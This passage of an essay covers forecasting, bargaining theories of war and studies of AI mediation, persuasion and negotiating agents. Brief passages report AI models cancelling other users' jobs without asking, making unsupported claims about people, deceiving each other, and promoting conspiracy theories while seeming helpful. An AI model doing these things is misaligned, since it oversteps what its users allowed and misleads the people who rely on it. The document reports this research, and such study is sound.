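A forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction. Suppose a road would have a 60-minute delay if nobody warned the drivers, and each minute of predicted delay persuades enough of them to stay away to cut the real delay by half a minute. If the app predicts f minutes, the real delay is

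60 − f/2

Suppose a traffic app's forecast of a 60-minute delay would lead to a delay of 30 minutes, while a forecast of 40 minutes would lead to a delay of 40. If the app knows how drivers will respond, it can publish the 40-minute forecast and be correct.

An accurate public forecast isn't always possible. If a government will prevent a riot whenever it hears that one is coming, and a riot will happen otherwise, then a public forecast will be wrong whether it predicts a riot or not. A warning that led the government to prevent the riot would be useful, but it would look like a false alarm afterwards, which makes warning systems hard to evaluate.

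Opponents go further and try to be unpredictable. Suppose an army can attack by one of two roads and its general decides by tossing a coin. Before the toss, no person or AI can guess the road correctly more than half the time on average. Real commanders aren't that random, and an AI could learn their habits from past battles. But commanders who know this have a reason to become harder to predict, and they can use an AI to remove those habits or leave false clues. The defender may gain more from a drone that can see which road the army has taken than from better predictions.

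### Controlling what nobody can predict

The drone works because it replaces a long forecast with a quick measurement. The same approach works in physical systems. If errors double every two days, an uncorrected error grows about 33,000-fold in a month. An operator who can measure and correct the system every two days faces an error that has doubled only once. According to Gwern, the physicist Freeman Dyson summed up the mathematician John von Neumann's hopes as Predicting the stable processes and controlling the unstable ones.

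Instability can even reduce the effort needed to control a system, because a small push has a large effect later. In the early 1980s NASA wanted to send a satellite called ISEE-3 to a comet, but the satellite had little fuel. The combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun makes some paths very sensitive to small changes, so engineers could redirect the satellite with small engine burns and five passes by the Moon. It reached the comet in 1985. The engineers had to forecast its path well enough to choose each burn, but they could measure its position and correct course as they went.

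Nobody can yet steer the weather with small pushes. The atmosphere is sensitive to them, but a meteorologist would have to know which push would turn a storm away from one city without sending it towards another. For now, people can limit a storm's damage more easily than they can control the storm, by building flood defences or moving out of its way.

AI could help a great deal with this kind of control because it can monitor thousands of instruments and respond within milliseconds. An electricity grid operator doesn't need to know next month's demand to the minute if batteries can respond as soon as it changes. But control also requires a way to change the system and permission to use it. Engineers could fire a satellite's engine whenever they liked, but a mediator who sees a war coming can only make proposals that either side can reject.

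## Why better reasoning does not by itself end conflict

If two countries could foresee how a war between them would end, they could agree to that outcome at the start and avoid the destruction. Yet wars keep happening. Even leaders who reason perfectly can still end up fighting, as the political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). So AI could prevent most wars by giving leaders better advice only if most wars have the simplest explanation, which is that leaders are angry or overconfident and miscalculate.

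### A settlement that both sides should prefer

Suppose two countries, North and South, both claim territory worth 100. If they fight, North has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, South has a 40 percent chance, and the war costs each of them 10. On average, North can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and South can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Both would do better with any agreement that gives North between 50 and 70 and leaves the rest to South. These settlements form the bargaining range. If North's chance of winning is p percent, and the war costs North c_N and South c_S, the range runs from

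p − c_N to p + c_S

The width of the range equals the two countries' combined losses from fighting. A stronger North can demand more, but some agreement is still better for both countries than war. A conflict of interests or values therefore doesn't by itself explain a war. Neither does the lack of a world government, because even when nobody stops countries from fighting, they could still choose an agreement that avoids those losses.

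The calculation assumes that neither leader likes gambling for its own sake and that the countries can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks the first assumption nearly always holds, with Hitler as a possible exception. He gives three reasons why rational leaders might fail to agree on a deal within the bargaining range: they have secrets, they can't trust each other's promises, or they can't divide what they are fighting over.

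### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose South thinks its chance of winning is 70 percent. It then expects 60 from fighting and won't accept less, while North still wants at least 50. The demands add up to 110, so no division of the territory satisfies both.

North and South could avoid this by sharing what they know about their armies and working out the odds together. But each has a reason to mislead the other, because a country that seems stronger gets a better deal, and one that reveals its plans may lose the advantage they offer.

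Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan's leaders had a clear picture of Russian forces in the region from their spies, and they knew how much their own army had improved. Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia made no real concessions because its leaders didn't believe Japan would dare to attack.

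Japan could hardly correct that belief. Russia had no reason to trust a boast, and Japan could have backed it up only by explaining how it planned to win, which would have helped Russia prepare.

Countries can make a threat more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, because a bluffing country is less willing to do so. But mobilising can itself make war more likely.

Even when both sides agree on the odds, one may choose to risk war. Suppose North doesn't know whether a war would cost South 10 or 30. If it would cost 10, South will let North have up to 70 to avoid fighting, and if it would cost 30, up to 90. North can demand 70 and be sure of peace. But if it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that war would cost South 30, demanding 90 gives it an average of

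0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74

That is better than 70, even though the demand leads to war 40 percent of the time. North has made no mistake, and a more intelligent adviser would recommend the same demand. South can't solve the problem by announcing that war would cost it only 10, because it would say so even if the cost were higher.

Most tense disputes still end without war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular dispute turned violent is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

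### The price of honesty

A theorem from economics shows how hard it is to remove the motive to bluff. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a seller with one object and one potential buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and either might value it more. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, unless an outsider adds money, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that the object is sold if and only if the buyer values it more.

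In their main example, the seller's value and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the two traded whenever the buyer's value was higher, they would gain an average of 16.7 between them, including the half of cases where they have nothing to gain. But a buyer who understates the object's value gets a lower price whenever the sale still goes through. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains that, to make honesty worthwhile, a procedure must give the buyer and the seller each the whole gain from trade on average. It must therefore pay out twice what the trade produces, and an outsider would have to pay the missing 16.7.

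Under the best possible procedure without a subsidy, a sale happens only when the buyer values the object at least 25 more than the seller does. The two can achieve this by naming prices at the same time and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. The seller then does best by asking for 25 more than two thirds of their own value, and the buyer by offering 8.3 more than two thirds of theirs. If the object is worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, the seller asks for 51.7 and the buyer offers 48.3. They don't trade, although a sale would have made them better off by 20 in total.

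This procedure produces an average gain of 14.1, or 84 percent of what is possible. It misses 44 percent of the worthwhile sales, mostly those that would have gained little.

Better reasoning can't raise that 84 percent limit, because the theorem assumes that both people reason perfectly. It also covers every set of bargaining rules, including any that an AI might invent. AI could help people who bargain badly get closer to the limit. But people misstate their interests because they gain from it, and an intelligent adviser would help each client exaggerate by the most profitable amount.

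The theorem matters less in markets with many buyers and sellers, where the losses shrink towards zero, but most wars have only a few parties. It also requires real doubt about whether any deal would help, which is often absent in a war. For example, North was unsure of South's costs, but a split of 60 to 40 would have suited both countries whatever those costs were. A rule that allowed them only that split or war would have kept the peace, but nobody could have made North follow it.

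### Promises that nobody can enforce

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but at least one of them can't be trusted to keep it. Suppose North is growing stronger and will soon have a 90 percent chance of winning a war against South. It will then accept no less than 80 of the 100 at stake, which leaves South with at most 20. South can get 30 by fighting now. North would promise South 40 to prevent that, but South knows that North will gain by breaking the promise once it is stronger.

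In this example, neither country has a secret, and they agree about the odds, the costs and each other's motives. South doesn't need to fear an invasion either. As Fearon puts it, a declining country attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. Here the shift is worth 30 and peace saves only 20. If North's chance of winning were going to rise only to 75 percent, North would settle for as little as 65 afterwards, so South could hope for up to 35 and might accept peace.

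A large advantage from striking first causes the same problem. Suppose North would win 75 percent of the time if it attacked first, but only 45 percent if South attacked first. North then needs at least 65 to leave South alone, and South needs at least 45 to leave North alone, so together they again need 110. Fearon doubts that this alone starts many wars, since countries often live in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it mainly makes other disputes harder to settle.

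The events before the Second World War show that better information can even make war more likely. In 1938 British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions, hoping to satisfy him. They became more certain about him after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the east that he could not "see any way of accommodating him". Powell concludes that Britain went to war after learning that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy, and not because it was uncertain.

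Civil wars also raise doubts about the idea that fighting continues because the two sides keep secrets from each other. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time both sides usually know each other's strength quite well. One reason they keep fighting is that rebels who accept peace usually have to give up their weapons, and the government can then break its word.

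The commitment theory also has a gap. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that, as it stood, it did not explain how such wars end with both sides surviving.

Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, seem impossible to divide. Fearon doubts that this causes many wars, because countries can pay each other, trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Powell adds that there is always an agreement better than war. If North and South drew lots with a 60 percent chance for North, North could expect 60 and South 40, compared with 50 and 30 from fighting. But after the draw, the loser has nothing and can still do better by starting a war, so a prize that can't be divided creates the same commitment problem.

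### Leaders who gain from war

A person can benefit from starting a war that harms their country. Fearon thinks this is very important in practice, though he leaves it out of his theory. Powell shows how it can happen.

Suppose North's president receives a tenth of whatever the country has while in office, and nothing afterward. A settlement would give North 60 but leave the president with only a 40 percent chance of staying in power, perhaps because voters would see the deal as weak. The president can therefore expect 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 from settling. A war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, leaving 80 for North if it won. North has a 60 percent chance of winning, and victory would give the president a 90 percent chance of staying in office. The president can therefore expect 0.6 × 0.9 × 8 = 4.3 from war, even though the country's expected share falls from 60 to 48.

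The country could in theory pay the president to make peace. But a president who has left office can't force a successor to keep paying, so this is another promise that nobody can enforce.

### Values that people refuse to sell

In the bargaining model, people would trade anything they value for enough of something else. Many people reject such trades when a dispute concerns their religion, their homeland or an old injustice. Psychologists call the commitments people refuse to trade "sacred values", even when they aren't religious.

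In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people react to offers involving values they hold sacred. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. About half of the settlers and students, and more than 80 percent of the refugees, said that no benefit to their people could justify giving up something they held sacred, such as the land or the right of refugees to return.

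The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a peace deal. In one experiment, the basic version asked settlers to accept Israel's withdrawal from 99 percent of the West Bank. The second added a US payment to Israel of a billion dollars a year for 100 years. In the third, instead of the payment, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

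The extra benefit reduced opposition among people without a sacred value at stake, as the bargaining model predicts. But it made people with a sacred value at stake angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. A painful concession by the other side worked much better. Among Palestinian students, for example, a symbolic Israeli concession cut the odds of intense anger roughly in half. It didn't make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so they seem to have valued the gesture itself.

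The deals were hypothetical, and people may not do what they say in a survey. But leaders have made similar statements. In 2006 the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad told the researchers that Israel should first apologise for what happened to Palestinians in 1948, and that the two sides could then negotiate over the right of return. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Scott Atran, one of the researchers, as saying that material offers could also backfire in other disputes, including the one over Iran's nuclear programme.

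A more intelligent negotiator could avoid offering money where it would offend, and might think of a gesture both sides could accept. But people may value an apology because it is hard for their opponents to make. If an AI writes the apology and no leader is willing to defend it at home, it may mean very little to them.

### What AI could change

AI could most directly help prevent wars that start from mistakes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that advanced AI might be less prone to the emotions and errors that distort human decisions. It could also monitor compliance with arms control agreements, making cheating harder to hide.

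Secrets are harder to deal with, because both sides would need to trust the same estimate of the odds. In principle, a single AI could study the military plans of North and South, report only that North would win 60 percent of the time, and then erase everything it had seen. If both countries believed the figure, their combined minimum demands would fall from 110 to 80, and they could settle. But each would have to trust the AI and believe that its rival had not given it false plans. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes how people hesitate to share information in a negotiation because the other side might exploit it, and reports that even confidentiality agreements designed for AI do not reliably prevent leaks.

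The estimate could also reveal too much. If Russia had learned from a trusted machine in 1904 that Japan had an even chance of winning, it might have compromised, or it might have sent more troops before Japan could attack.

Enforceable agreements could help with more causes of war, because so many of them are commitment problems. Computer programs, unlike people, can show exactly how they will make a decision. Suppose two countries would each gain by secretly building a weapon, whatever the other did, but both would prefer a world without it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that an unconditional promise not to build the weapon doesn't solve this, because the other country can take advantage of it. A conditional promise can, if each country binds itself to hold back only when the other has done the same.

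Two programs could make such a promise by reading each other's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a 2004 result showing that this can produce full cooperation even if the programs meet only once. Early versions worked only if the two programs matched exactly. In later experiments, AI models that could read each other's programs sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived each other. Governments would also be reluctant to publish the code of a military system. Above all, the program must control something that matters, because it binds nobody if a president can switch it off and order the weapon anyway.

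Another approach is to prevent the sudden change that makes promises hard to believe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using devices built into AI hardware to assure other countries that a nation's AI development won't threaten their security or upset the balance of power. This could reduce the motive for preventive war, provided the devices were hard to tamper with and no country had a large secret stock of chips without them.

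### What AI could make worse

AI could also cause larger and faster shifts in power than countries have faced before, especially if a small lead in AI helps a country build still better AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that rivals might take preventive action, and gives two precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build nuclear weapons, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so the precedents show that the temptation to strike first is real and that countries can resist it.

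Nuclear weapons give rivals a strong reason to avoid war. If a war did damage worth 50 to North and 50 to South, peace would save them 100 in total, and no change in the odds of winning could make fighting over the territory worthwhile. The danger would return if AI could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon thinks that countermeasures could prevent this and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A country might still attack if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that its survival was at risk.

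In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could promise never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. One main difficulty they see is that the penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed what even an aggressive American government could gain, and a fine that seems enormous today might be trivial in a much richer economy. The other is that governments change, so rivals would have to trust future leaders too. They are more hopeful about a realistic situation in which rivals aren't sure that AI will bring dominance or that America would abuse it. The promise then only has to reduce rivals' fear enough to make war a bad choice.

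Secrecy is likely to get worse, because it is harder for inspectors to measure an AI system's capabilities than to count missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that one side could also enter a crisis without knowing that its computers had already been hacked. The attacker can't use the hack as a threat without revealing it, which would let the other side repair the damage. Japan's leaders had much the same problem in 1904, when threatening Russia with their war plan would have let Russia prepare for it.

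Wars would also be harder to prevent if they did less harm to the countries fighting them. If machines replaced most soldiers and North and South each lost only 2 by fighting, the bargaining range would shrink from 50–70 to 58–62. A disagreement about the odds of more than four percentage points would then rule out a settlement, compared with 20 before. Leaders who gain from war would also find it easier to start one if few of their own citizens were likely to die.

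If both sides have equally capable AI advisers, each will get better at both bluffing and spotting bluffs, so it isn't clear that they will settle more often. Good advice can even hurt the country that receives it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which a defender faces one of two equally likely situations and can guess which it is or decline to guess. At the same time, an attacker chooses between two moves, L and R. Each cell shows what the defender gets, then what the attacker gets.

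| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without advice, a guess is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker expects this and plays R, and the defender gets 3. If an AI privately tells the defender which situation it faces, a correct guess is better than declining, whatever the attacker does. The attacker knows about the AI, so it switches to L, and the defender gets only 2. Although the AI's advice is accurate, the defender would do better without an adviser if it could prove to the attacker that it had none.

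Amodei doubts that AI will by its nature favour either peace or democracy. He worries that it will improve propaganda and surveillance, which would help autocrats stay in power. But he thinks that if democracies control the most powerful AI, it may come to favour democracy everywhere, partly because dictators would find it harder to block free information.

To bring that about, he wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI, limit its rivals' access to chips and achieve military superiority. The coalition would then share the benefits of AI with countries that support it, and he hopes that even its opponents will eventually accept the offer. Under the bargaining model, this plan could be dangerous because the coalition would be creating a large shift in power and asking its rivals to trust what it would do afterwards. Its offer would be easier to believe if the coalition gave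 them something lasting, such as advanced chips or the factories to make them, while they were still strong. But that would also help them catch up, which the plan is meant to prevent.

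## What AI mediation and negotiation have achieved

Some people disagree mainly because they misunderstand each other, believe things that are false, or can't find wording that both sides would accept, rather than because of bluffing or broken promises. AI has helped with all three problems in experiments, but most participants were volunteers who lost nothing if they failed to agree.

### The Habermas Machine

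*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would agree if they could debate under ideal conditions.

The researchers put volunteers in the UK into small groups, usually of five, and asked them questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members didn't talk to one another. Each wrote a short paragraph in private, and the machine turned the paragraphs into group statements by simulating an election:

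- One language model drafts many possible statements.
- A second model reads each member's paragraph and predicts how that member would rank the drafts.
- The program counts the predicted rankings as votes, using a rule that stops similar drafts from splitting the vote.

The members then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The machine used the criticisms to write new statements, and the members voted again. Each question took about 15 minutes. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the simulated election increased people's support more than any other part of the system.

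To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 more groups and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement that beat the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

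The criticisms improved the result. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time. Minorities made up 29 percent of a divided group on average, and the weight of their opinions rose from about that share in the first statement to 36 percent in the revised one.

Views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in every five groups. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. But groups converged about as much when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so the benefit may come from a well-drafted compromise, whoever writes it.

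200 people chosen to represent the UK population used the machine in three weekly online sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. The surveys came immediately before and after the discussions, so they can't show whether the new opinions lasted.

### What the machine leaves out

The participants had little reason to misstate their views, because nothing depended on the outcome. In a real negotiation, people could write more extreme paragraphs to pull the statement towards their side. Tessler and colleagues explain that counting rankings instead of strength of feeling makes exaggeration less useful. It can't remove the temptation entirely. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that, unless one person decides the outcome, any rule that picks one of three or more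 options from people's rankings without using chance will sometimes reward misreporting.

Other critics object to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that the machine searches for consensus, while Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organised around it. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* adds that AI should support the human relationships that democratic debate depends on. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement fairly instead of hiding it, but accept that people who never meet miss the chance to build relationships. The objection to consensus seems stronger for a citizens' assembly, where lasting disagreement may be healthy, than for a ceasefire, which needs a text both sides accept.

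People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which participants were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology.

How much time such a mediator could save is unclear. Tessler and colleagues give the example of patients, doctors and officials taking 20 years to revise the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Instant drafting would shorten only the time they spent looking for acceptable wording. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save people time, but each representative would have to predict what its person could accept.

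### Changing what people believe

AI can also argue with one person at a time. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the AI about something else. The arguments reduced belief in the conspiracy theories by about 20 percent. The researchers followed up one of their two experiments two months later and found that the effect was still there.

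*Science* issued an expression of concern about this paper in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had found their analysis did not consistently apply the screening rules described in the paper. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and they still show the 20 percent drop and that it lasted.

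*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a later study of why the method works, reports two experiments with 2,193 people in total. In the second, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, while it fell by 1.4 points in the control group. About 23 percent of the believers ended up thinking their theory was more likely false than true, but most still believed it, though less firmly.

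The first experiment removed one feature of the conversation at a time. When the researchers told the AI to persuade people without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the normal version. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate, though these comparisons could have missed a difference smaller than about half of the effect. Still, the result is encouraging for mediation, because hostile parties may never accept that an AI is neutral. People who distrusted AI also changed their minds, though somewhat less.

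The method also works on some politically divisive beliefs. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American presidential election. The conversations reduced confidence in those claims, most of all among the firmest believers. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that AI can also counter emerging conspiracy theories.

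Correcting a false belief may reduce hatred based on it. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that fact-based conversations durably weakened such beliefs and made participants view Jews more favourably. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study.

### Hostility returns within a week

Most hostility between groups does not depend on one false claim, and it seems harder to reduce for long. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had 1,104 American Democrats chat for five minutes with an AI that either played a typical Republican explaining views on the environment or debated cats and dogs. Immediately afterwards, those who had talked to the simulated Republican felt about 10 points warmer towards Republicans on a 100-point scale. A week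 later the difference was about one point, which could be due to chance. When the researchers combined these results with those of an earlier experiment, they found that a small effect remained after a week.

The contrast between two months and one week should be treated with caution because the conspiracy study and this one used different conversations. One plausible explanation is that people remember a convincing fact, while news and social media renew their dislike of the other party every day. If so, a single conversation with an AI would do little to ease a long conflict, though regular conversations might do more.

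Such a conversation could still be useful just before a meeting. In another of the experiments, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans chose between talking to a real member of the other party and spending three minutes thinking about their own death. Among those who had first chatted with an AI representing the other party, 67 percent chose to talk to the real person, compared with 61 percent of the control group.

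AI can also help while opponents are talking. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in each online political conversation an assistant that suggested how to word messages. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, though neither changed their position on policy. That might be enough for negotiators, who can make a deal without agreeing on principles.

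### AI in real disputes

AI is better suited to commercial arbitration than to most disputes, because both companies have agreed in advance to accept the result and courts can enforce it. The AI needs to be accurate but doesn't have to persuade the loser. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that both sides argue only in writing. The AI drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it becomes final. Researchers could test whether the AI is as fair as a person by having human arbitrators decide the same cases without seeing its drafts.

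Governments have used simpler software to consult the public. In 2015 Taiwan used a program called Pol.is to ask people how to regulate the taxi company Uber. Pol.is groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements and highlights the statements that every group supports. The government drew on these points of agreement when it wrote new rules. Nobody can say how much the software contributed, because we don't know what an ordinary consultation would have produced.

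In 2020 the United Nations used an AI program, Remesh, to ask hundreds of people in Yemen and Libya what they wanted from a peace settlement. The consultations gave mediators the opinions of people who would never have taken part in the talks, but did not measure whether this made the armed groups more likely to agree. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* used AI in discussions among Afghans, but it measured how much women contributed, not whether the AI settled any dispute.

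Better monitoring doesn't necessarily stop a war either. International observers in eastern Ukraine used patrols, drones and cameras, and recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017. AI could have searched the footage faster and perhaps identified more of those responsible. But both sides kept fighting even though they knew observers were recording it.

### Agents that bargain for people

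Some companies already let AI negotiate for them. In a 2021 trial, Walmart used a chatbot to bargain with 89 suppliers over discounts and payment terms. Walmart reported reaching deals with 64 percent of them and saving an average of 1.5 percent. However, the chatbot negotiated only on Walmart's behalf, and the savings may simply have come at the suppliers' expense.

A group can do worse when each person has their own agent than when one agent serves everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 simulated scenarios without human users. In some, up to 16 researchers shared a limited computing budget. In others, programmers competed to get their fixes into a software release, or urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. Sometimes one agent served everyone, and sometimes each person had an agent that could message the other agents.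 The table shows how close Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came to the best possible result.

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with the best fix tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | better than one agent for everyone in groups of four and eight |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged a shared meal or trip for which one person had a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

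Many of the failures had little to do with conflicting interests. In the computing scenarios, the share of agents that did anything at all fell sharply as the group grew. For one model, it fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of 16. In the fourth setting, the ordering agent nearly always received the special request but often placed the order before reading it. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of Opus 5's failed attempts, while simply rerunning them fixed 46 percent.

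Other failures looked more like conflict. Some models repeatedly cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. Agents arranging meals and trips also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the team runs.

Even agents that share a goal can fail to coordinate. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol completed six on average. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, but giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. Agents that run on the same model and see the same information probably tend to make the same choice, even when different choices would help the group.

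The fixes in *Worse Together* are encouraging because they were simple. In the computing scenarios, adding a lead agent that could only give advice helped. But the agents in those scenarios had no reason to resist a sensible plan, because their users' requests competed only mildly and left room for compromise. No scenario required an agent to give up territory or disarm.

### From volunteers to armed parties

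Volunteers in studies of AI mediation have already agreed to let an AI take part, but in a war, one party's refusal can be enough to stop a mediator. If five armed groups each had a 70 percent chance of accepting an AI mediator, and decided independently, the chance that all five would accept it would be about 17 percent.

Some people may find it easier to talk to an AI than to an opponent. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured how long American partisans would spend thinking about their own death to avoid a three-minute conversation with the other side. On average, they would spend 9.7 minutes to avoid talking to a person and 5.1 minutes to avoid talking to an AI. An AI that carried proposals between leaders who refused to meet might therefore get talks started sooner.

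The leaders would need good reason to trust an AI mediator. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told AI models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory in conversations with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it. People who talked to an AI promoting the theory rated the AI as more informative than those who talked to one arguing against it, and trusted AI more afterwards. A mediator can therefore seem helpful while misleading everyone. Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their power to mislead, but armed parties would need a way to check that their mediator had this instruction and followed it.

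Leaders must then persuade their own people to accept the deal. In 1978 the American president, Jimmy Carter, brought the leaders of Egypt and Israel to Camp David. Working rather like the Habermas Machine, his team took a single text back and forth between the two sides and revised it after each round of criticism, producing 23 drafts in 13 days. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, accepted a peace that most Arab governments condemned, and Islamist soldiers who opposed it killed him in 1981. Leaders could use AI to consult both populations and learn which concessions their own people might accept, but it could do much less about a small group willing to kill to stop a deal.

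Israel finished withdrawing from Egypt's Sinai peninsula in April 1982, three and a half years after Camp David. Drafting the agreement instantly would have saved less than two weeks. The two countries also needed help to make their promises believable. The United States gave both billions of dollars in aid, and a multinational force has monitored the Sinai since 1982.

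## Laws, consent and the pace of adoption

A technology can work and still go unused for years. Officials have to permit it, someone has to accept the blame if it goes wrong, workers have to learn it, and people who would live near it may refuse it. AI can shorten some of these delays, but others exist to give people time to decide whether to accept the technology.

### Fifteen years of permission, three of construction

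The SunZia power line runs 550 miles across New Mexico and Arizona and carries electricity from more than 900 wind turbines. It went into full operation in June 2026. *How the biggest renewable energy project in US history finally got built* (Herschander, 2026) puts the whole effort at 20 years, but construction took less than three.

The developer proposed the line in 2008, according to Reuters' *U.S. advances major southwestern transmission project* (2023). The federal Bureau of Land Management granted a right-of-way across public land in 2016, according to its *SunZia Frequently Asked Questions for Record of Decision Notice of Availability* (2023). *US Greenlights Major Transmission Line* (Bryan, 2023) reports that the Defense Department and others objected to the route, and the developer had to apply to change it. The Bureau's document also gives the date of that application, and the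 Federal Permitting Dashboard, a government website, gives the date of the final decision.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to first federal right-of-way | 2008 to September 2016 | about 8 years |
| First right-of-way to request for a new route | September 2016 to March 2020 | 3.5 years |
| Request to final federal decision | March 2020 to June 2023 | 3.2 years |
| Last permissions | June to September 2023 | 3 months |
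| Construction and testing | September 2023 to June 2026 | 2.8 years |

If robots had built the line instantly, the project would have taken about 15 years instead of 18, a speedup of only 1.2 times. T&D World's *Bureau of Land Management Approves SunZia Southwest Transmission Project* reports that the bureau's last formal review took less than two years. If all the permissions had taken two years in total, the line could have been running in less than five.

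Officials caused only part of the delay. The developer also had to find investors and buyers for the electricity, and it needed state, county, local and private permissions as well as federal ones. AI could have compared thousands of routes, predicted the military's objection before the first application, and drafted the environmental studies in days. But faster paperwork wouldn't necessarily change the mind of a landowner who doesn't want a power line.

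### Delays that protect people

Some people thought the government had approved SunZia too quickly. In January 2024 two Native American nations, the Tohono O'odham and the San Carlos Apache, sued over the route through Arizona's San Pedro Valley. They argued that officials hadn't properly consulted them about places of religious and cultural importance. A judge dismissed the case, and an appeals court revived it in May 2025, but construction continued in the meantime. For the two nations, more consultation was a chance to protect places that nobody could rebuild, though a family in California waiting for cleaner electricity might see it as pure delay.

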